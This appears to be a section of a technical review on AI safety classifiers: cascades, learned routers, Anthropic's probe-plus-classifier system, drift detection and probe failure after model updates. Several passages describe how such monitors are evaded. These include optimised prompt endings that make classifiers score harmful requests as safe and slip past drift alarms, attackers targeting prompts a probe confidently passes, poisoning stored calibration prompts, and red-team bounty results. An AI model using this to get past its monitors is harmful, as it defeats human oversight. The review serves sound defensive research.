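The cascade and the large classifier can disagree only on texts that the small classifier decides. The cascade therefore beats the large classifier only if the small one makes fewer errors on those texts than the large one would. The large classifier must then make some errors that the small one avoids. The small classifier must also have low confidence on most of the texts it would get wrong, so that they go to the large one.

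Some cascades have no upper threshold, so the small classifier can only pass a text or escalate it to the large classifier. The cascade flags a text only if the small classifier escalates it and the large one flags it. Such a cascade can have fewer false flags than the large classifier alone, but never fewer misses.

In their study of classifiers that use less compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that cascades of this kind sometimes did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone. They think this happened because the small classifier screened out many more of the large one's false flags than of its correct detections. With a moving-average probe or a retrained last layer as the small classifier, the cascade reduced compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

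### A probe backed by Gemini

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either classifier alone. Sending more prompts to Flash than at the best setting raised the error, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than Flash on the prompts where the probe was confident.

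The gain is consistent with the two classifiers having different weaknesses. The probe was better on known jailbreaks and very long attacks, and Flash was better on multi-turn attacks and stories. However, their average error rates don't show how often both were wrong about the same prompt.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also identified the best setting from test results, which may slightly overstate the cascade's performance.

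Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if the escalated prompts were of average length. The reported saving must therefore come from a setting that escalates fewer prompts, or from escalated prompts that were much shorter than average.

Cascades that used Flash as the large classifier did better at every cost than cascades that used the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

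### A word-based classifier that is confidently wrong

Majhi and colleagues' GuardChain pipeline first blocks prompts that match a keyword filter. LightGBM, the word-based classifier made of decision trees, then scores the remaining prompts and classifies those below 0.35 or above 0.65. Prompts with scores from 0.35 to 0.65 go to the language model Mamba-130M.

On prompts from unfamiliar sources, adding Mamba raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573. The appendix has counts of what happened to the 3,196 attacks at each stage.

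| Stages in use | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 1 | 3,195 | 0 |
| Keyword filter and LightGBM | 889 | 2,307 | 3 |
| Keyword filter, LightGBM and Mamba | 1,286 | 1,910 | 7 |

As noted earlier, LightGBM confidently passed at most 60% of the attacks, not the 72% that the paper reports. Mamba missed about 80 attacks when it classified every prompt, so it can account for at most about 80 of the 1,910 that the full pipeline missed. LightGBM must have confidently passed the rest, which is at least about 1,830 attacks, or 57%.

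In the miss-rate formula, a is therefore between 0.57 and 0.60. Replacing Mamba with a perfect language model would have raised F1 to only about 0.60 if LightGBM let through 1,830 attacks, and to less if it let through more. Mamba recovered 397 attacks, but its training data probably included the "unfamiliar" sources, so a language model that had never encountered them might have recovered fewer.

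The pipeline also saved less than Majhi and colleagues estimate. They estimate that it costs $3.58 per million requests on these prompts, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone. Their figure appears to include only the cost of the stage that classified each prompt, but escalated prompts have already gone through LightGBM. Including both stages for those prompts raises the cost to about $4.15. The pipeline was also slower than Mamba alone, taking 43 milliseconds per request instead of 24, because LightGBM takes longer than Mamba does on a graphics card.

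On familiar prompts, the full pipeline did worse than LightGBM or Mamba alone, mainly because neither model could correct the keyword filter's errors. If those errors were all false positives, the filter must have blocked roughly 400 of the 2,756 harmless prompts.

Majhi and colleagues justify the design partly by noting that an SVM's errors and Mamba's overlapped by only 23% on familiar prompts. They conclude that the two classifiers "fail on disjoint inputs", but 23% is a large overlap for classifiers that are each wrong about 4% of the time. If it means that both were wrong on 23% of the prompts that at least one misclassified, they shared about 90 errors, compared with about nine expected by chance. Choosing the right classifier for each prompt could still remove most of the errors, but the SVM's score would have to indicate which prompts to escalate to Mamba.

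Escalating more prompts helps but takes more compute. Majhi and colleagues paired Mamba with an SVM that had apparently trained on normal spelling, and tested the pair on altered spelling. When they widened the range of SVM scores that triggered escalation, F1 rose from 0.492 to 0.825, but the share of prompts sent to Mamba rose from 6% to 55%. At that point the cascade would take more than half as much compute as Mamba alone, which had an F1 of 0.927.

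### Learning which prompts to escalate

A small classifier's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which prompts to escalate to the large classifier, because it doesn't measure whether the large one would classify them correctly. Escalating a prompt that both would get wrong uses more compute without fixing the error, and escalating one that only the small classifier would get right creates an error.

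Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router, *SafeRoute*, to find the prompts where escalation helps. They ran the one-billion and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 on labelled examples and marked those that only the large one classified correctly. The router is a three-layer neural network that learns to recognise these examples from the small guard's internal activations, so it needs little extra computation.

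On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A perfect router, which would use the large guard only where it corrected the small one, would have scored 0.810 while escalating 5.1% of examples. It would beat the large guard by this much because the small guard is right about many examples that the large one gets wrong. No real router can do this consistently, since it would need to know the correct labels.

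Lee and colleagues' router identified the marked examples with an average F1 of 0.496 across six test sets. A simpler rule, which escalated whenever the small guard's probability of harm was between about 11% and 89%, scored 0.347. Correcting the small guard's overconfidence with temperature scaling lowered the simpler rule's F1 to 0.166, probably because more of the guard's probabilities then fell within that range. Better calibration can therefore make a cascade worse unless the operator also adjusts the thresholds.

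With the router, the two guards together performed about as well as the large guard alone on the original task of detecting harm, and took less time. In HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak attacks, the router sent persuasive prompts to the large guard most often, and these were also the prompts on which the small guard most often needed correcting.

Like a classifier, a router can fail on unfamiliar text. Lee and colleagues trained their router on WildGuardMix. It did worse than the simpler rule on OpenAI's moderation dataset, scoring 0.350 against 0.417. They warn that the router depends heavily on training data that represents the traffic it will handle.

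Majhi and colleagues trained a router that escalated fewer prompts when LightGBM made more errors. They trained it on normally spelled prompts, using LightGBM's score and measurements such as prompt length. On familiar prompts, it escalated 1.1% of prompts and slightly outperformed a rule that escalated prompts whose scores fell within a fixed range. On garbled prompts, where LightGBM made far more errors, the router escalated only 0.4% and its F1 was 0.314, compared with 0.387 for the fixed range.

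### Anthropic's production cascade

The strongest practical evidence for cascades comes from the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every conversation while the model is replying. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model, also scores the conversation. The system then combines the two:

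final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's evidence therefore still counts after escalation, whereas in GuardChain the last classifier's verdict replaces the earlier ones.

To choose this design, the researchers tested combinations on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe alone did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, and averaging their scores worked much better than either. Combining the Haiku classifier with another language model a third of its size helped only modestly. The smaller language model's ranking of the conversations was closer to the Haiku classifier's than the probe's was, so the probe probably added more new information.

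The researchers also had people attack four complete systems, offering up to $35,000 for a method that worked across eight questions about such weapons. This was an adaptive test, unlike the one on recorded attacks. In the table, an attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Attempts |
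|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade of probe and language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost formula explains most of the difference in cost between the two cascades. In the cascade of two language models, the smaller model cost a third as much as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger model on everything. The probe costs almost nothing to run and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the figure for its cascade was about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

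The evidence on robustness is weaker. The probe cascade had the lowest rate of serious attacks per attempt, but that rate is based on a single attack. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the two cascades.

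Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe cascade, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. No attacker in the reward programme for the earlier cascade found one either, but experts outside the programme later found such methods using automated tools and considerable effort.

The test also doesn't show how much of the robustness came from combining classifiers. Nobody ran the same attack programme on the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone, and the single classifier in the table came from an older model. The comparison on recorded attacks is better evidence that the combination helped, though those attackers had not been targeting the combination.

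A determined attacker might look for prompts that the probe confidently passes, since these never reach the language model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned of this weakness in cascades generally. For the cascade of two language models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the escalation threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their recorded attacks. This is safer than escalating only scores near 0.5, but a new kind of attack might still score below the threshold.

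### Dividing the question between two classifiers

Classifiers can also work together by answering different questions about the same text. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes the use of this approach in PAN, a set of text-analysis competitions. One task was to judge whether a model's written reasoning in response to a query was safe. The training examples were long and in one language, while the test examples were much shorter and covered more than 15 languages.

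Classifiers trained in the usual way did badly on the new texts. The macro F1 (the average of F1 for safe and unsafe examples) of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the test set. A TF-IDF classifier scored lower than XLM-RoBERTa in validation, at 0.793, but higher on the test set, at 0.500.

Condrey then split the task in two. Claude Sonnet judged whether the query was harmful, and more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages checked whether the reasoning contained a refusal. The system labelled an example unsafe if Claude judged the query harmful and no pattern matched. The system scored 0.640. Both parts ran on every example, so it saved no computation compared with running Claude alone.

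Refusals use a limited set of phrases, so patterns may work better on new topics when they detect refusals than when they detect harm. A heuristic based on refusals alone scored only 0.350, which suggests that Claude's judgment of the query was essential. Condrey doesn't report a score for Claude without the patterns, so how much the patterns contributed is unclear. The closest comparison is a group of five language models, which scored 0.551.

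Adding more judgments, and labelling an example unsafe if any one of them was "unsafe", raised the score to 0.660, third among seven teams. This rule can only reduce misses and increase false flags, so it helps when misses are the main problem.

Large models can agree on a wrong answer. In another PAN task, identifying whether a person or an AI had written a solution, Condrey accepted the answer of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet when they agreed and used LightGBM when they disagreed. This scored 0.85, compared with 0.69 for LightGBM alone. But on short texts the two Claude models sometimes made the same mistake, and the system didn't use LightGBM in those cases.

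## How do classifiers age, and how can an operator tell?

A safety classifier can become less accurate after deployment even if nobody changes it, because the texts it receives change. In one recent test, a classifier's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Operators can detect some changes without labelled data by watching for unusual scores, but this fails when new harmful texts get the same low scores as harmless ones.

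### Measured decline

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month and found the rise to 5.5% when they tested it on the other nine.

The jailbreak dates are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on one website, and the researchers sampled these templates according to users' votes at the time. The data therefore show changes in template popularity more than the full variety of new attacks. The study also assumes that the correct label for a prompt never changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of a new policy.

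In hate speech, familiar words can take on new meanings. "Gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult, and some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022.

Most of that fall probably reflects a smaller share of hateful posts. One small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. If so, GPT-4o's recall was about 81% in both years, and its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so the test compares posts from different years and doesn't show how the model aged after training.

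Di Bonaventura and colleagues also replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined synonym. Six of the 20 models then classified more than 10% of the sentences differently. GPT-4o did so for 9.4%, more often than several much smaller models.

*ParsHate* (2026) found a larger difference by testing a Persian hate-speech model on older tweets. The model scored above 88 in macro F1 on tweets from 2020–2022, close in time to its training data, but between the mid-50s and mid-60s on tweets from 2013–2015. Training on all years gave steadier results. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a lexicon of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites earlier studies that also found sharp drops in performance on texts far in time from the training data.

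### Small and large models over the same months

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to follow a word-based filter and a large guard model over the same period. Piet and colleagues offer the closest comparison, between neural classifiers trained on the same first month. The table shows their recall at a 1% false-positive rate over the period.

| Classifier | Never retrained | Retrained weekly, human labels | Retrained weekly, own labels |
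|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Same Llama, only a new final layer trained | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
| TinyLlama, a third of the size | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |

Without retraining, TinyLlama missed about three times as many jailbreaks as the larger model. The study doesn't report the smaller classifiers' scores month by month, so some of that gap may have existed from the start. Weekly retraining with human labels almost eliminated the gap.

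In the last column, the classifier trains on its own labels for each week's prompts. This worked for the fully fine-tuned Llama because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for its labels to stay accurate. It worked less well when the model started with only one week of human-labelled data, with recall at a 0.3% false-positive rate of 97.3% for weekly retraining and 95.6% for monthly retraining, compared with 99.8% for human labels at either interval. A classifier also can't learn from attacks it labels harmless. The self-trained Llama caught only 10–14% of successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its data.

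### Detecting a change without labels

An operator can't calculate recall on live traffic without labels, but can check whether the classifier's scores have changed. A sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the most recent scores, often the last 100, with a stored reference set:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The operator raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

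Because the test runs again with every new text, chance alone will eventually produce a large D. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) therefore ran the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

The test can't detect rare attacks. If a share m of the window is a new kind of traffic and the rest is unchanged, D can't exceed m except by chance. One of Leong's thresholds was 0.19, so the new traffic would have to make up roughly a fifth of the window. In a simulation, the test needed a share of about 20% to raise an alarm 80% of the time.

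A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over a longer period, took about 930 prompts to detect a share of 4% in the same simulation. But its false-alarm rate on varied harmless traffic was 6.6% in one run and 100% in another, and Leong didn't resolve the conflict.

### What an alarm means

Leong tested the KS method on two small encoders with 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

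- paraphrased harmful requests
- harmful requests in a mixture of languages
- harmful requests placed inside long harmless texts
- public jailbreaks
- harmful requests with automatically optimised endings.

In 86.8% of the 800 runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change raised no alarm. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Every changed stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms.

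The delay before an alarm depended on both the classifier and the change. Paraphrases triggered an alarm after 28 prompts on DeBERTa, one of the encoders, and after 70 on Llama Guard. Optimised endings triggered one after 37 prompts on DeBERTa and after 28 on Llama Guard.

DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the model received harmless traffic from several sources, including creative writing and computer code. The rate fell to 2.6% when Leong recalibrated the threshold on similar traffic. An operator should therefore choose the threshold using varied live traffic.

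These results measure how well the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm by correctly giving the harmful prompts high scores. On a real service, a wave of spam or a popular new topic could also trigger it. The study doesn't measure ageing either, because its "temporal" shift inserts public jailbreaks without regard to their dates.

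### Confident misses and labelled samples

A classifier can also lose accuracy without triggering an alarm. A TF-IDF filter can give a threat written in unfamiliar words the same low score as a harmless text. If many harmless texts already have that score, an increase in such threats hardly changes D.

Leong found the same problem with optimised endings that made DeBERTa score harmful prompts as safe. The KS test on DeBERTa's scores missed these endings in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave many of the same prompts high scores, and the test on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same 22 prompts, so these counts are only a demonstration.

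Comparing two classifiers can reveal some of these misses. In a separate test on 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack, Llama Guard's score differed enough on 37 of them to raise an alarm. But the comparison can't find texts that both classifiers miss.

Reviewers who label a random sample of traffic can find harmful texts that every classifier confidently passed. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and reviewers label 10,000 random texts. They will find about 100 harmful ones, and if the classifier flagged 90 of those, its recall is about 90%, give or take six percentage points. If only 0.01% of traffic is harmful, an equally precise estimate requires about a million labels.

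For rare harms, operators can sample more heavily from texts that score high or that classifiers disagree on, then weight each label to correct for the uneven sampling. They still need to label some texts that the classifier confidently passed. Even a small random sample helps estimate the false-positive rate, since nearly all of its texts are harmless.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to decide when a classifier should abstain. For each of n examples, the operator calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The cutoff is the k-th smallest error score, where

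k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

and ε is the error rate the operator will accept. With 999 examples and ε = 0.1, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score.

For a new text, the method keeps every label whose error score is at or below the cutoff. It abstains if it keeps both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither. Coverage is the share of texts whose kept labels include the correct one. On average, it is at least 90%, even for a poor classifier, which keeps both labels more often.

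The guarantee assumes that the new texts and the labelled examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, as when all are drawn at random from the same traffic. Drift breaks this assumption. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all traffic, so if one text in 10,000 is harmful, the method could exclude the correct label for every harmful text and still have 99.99% coverage.

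A weighted version tries to correct for drift. It gives each old example x the weight

w(x) = probability of x in new traffic / probability of x in old traffic.

This restores the guarantee if the weights are accurate and the rule for labelling texts hasn't changed. Operators have to estimate the weights. To estimate them, Leong trained a model to distinguish old texts from new ones, but for three of the four classifiers it separated them so well that every old example got the same minimum weight, and the correction had almost no effect.

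Reducing each text's representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised Llama Guard's coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%. However, all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the test didn't meet the method's assumptions. Leong also didn't measure how often the method abstained, which matters because keeping both labels for every text would give 100% coverage.

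### What each repair involves

The table compares one round of repair for each family. The times and label counts are rough estimates because none of these studies compares them directly. The times exclude labelling.

| Classifier | Repair | Time | New labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Edit the list | Minutes | None to edit; some to test | Flags harmless uses of a new entry |
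| TF-IDF classifier | Refit on recent texts | Minutes | Hundreds to thousands | Learns a new shortcut |
| Embedding classifier or probe | Refit the small classifier | Minutes, plus computing the vectors | Dozens to thousands | Learns a new shortcut; the old threshold no longer fits |
| Small encoder or guard model | Fine-tune | Hours or more | Thousands | Changes verdicts on unrelated texts |
| Prompted judge | Rewrite the policy | Minutes, plus testing | None to edit; hundreds to test | Changes verdicts under other rules |

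Labelling often takes longer than training. Leong fine-tuned each 86-million-parameter encoder in about two hours on an Apple computer, while labelling 2,000 texts at 30 seconds each takes almost 17 hours.

The best repair depends on what has changed. An operator can add a new slang term to a keyword filter as soon as someone notices it. After a policy change, the operator can rewrite a judge's prompt instead of relabeling old training data. Both edits still need testing on harmless texts.

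### When the monitored model is replaced

A probe can also become unreliable when the operator updates the chatbot it monitors. If the new model's activations have a different length, the probe's weights can't be used. If the length is the same, the probe will still run, but its scores may have shifted.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests of probes on 16 updates to public models. Before each update, they set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

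In the worst case, replacing a base version of Mistral with its chat version raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, although AUROC fell by less than 0.006. In another case, an update from one chat version to the next cut the detection rate from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. The probes still ranked prompts well, but their scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

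Ranking can also get worse. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, rarely harmed probes, but fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an 8.1-point drop after fine-tuning one model on just 256 examples. Shire and Kim may have seen smaller drops because they selected the best layer for each probe and averaged activations over the prompt, while *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested six fixed layers at the last token.

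Simulated updates can look much worse. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added noise to the embeddings used by a toxicity classifier. Its AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They describe the noise as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula implies about 30 degrees, a much larger change. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary updates, though it does show that average confidence can stay fairly high when a classifier fails.

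After an update, an operator can reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. In Shire and Kim's tests, this returned the false-positive rate to within about 2% of its target. The stored prompts need protection, because replacing ten of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful ones raised the threshold so far that the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold doesn't repair a probe's ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* repaired ranking in all 111 cases that needed it by using unlabelled prompts to learn a conversion from the new activations to the old model's coordinates. But when Shire and Kim tried one such conversion, the false-positive rate was still too high or too low by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 27 of their tests.

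Refitting the probe is more reliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The operator can reuse the old labelled prompts, because only their activations have changed. The operator also needs to set a new threshold and test the refitted probe on separate harmful and harmless prompts before the new model goes live.
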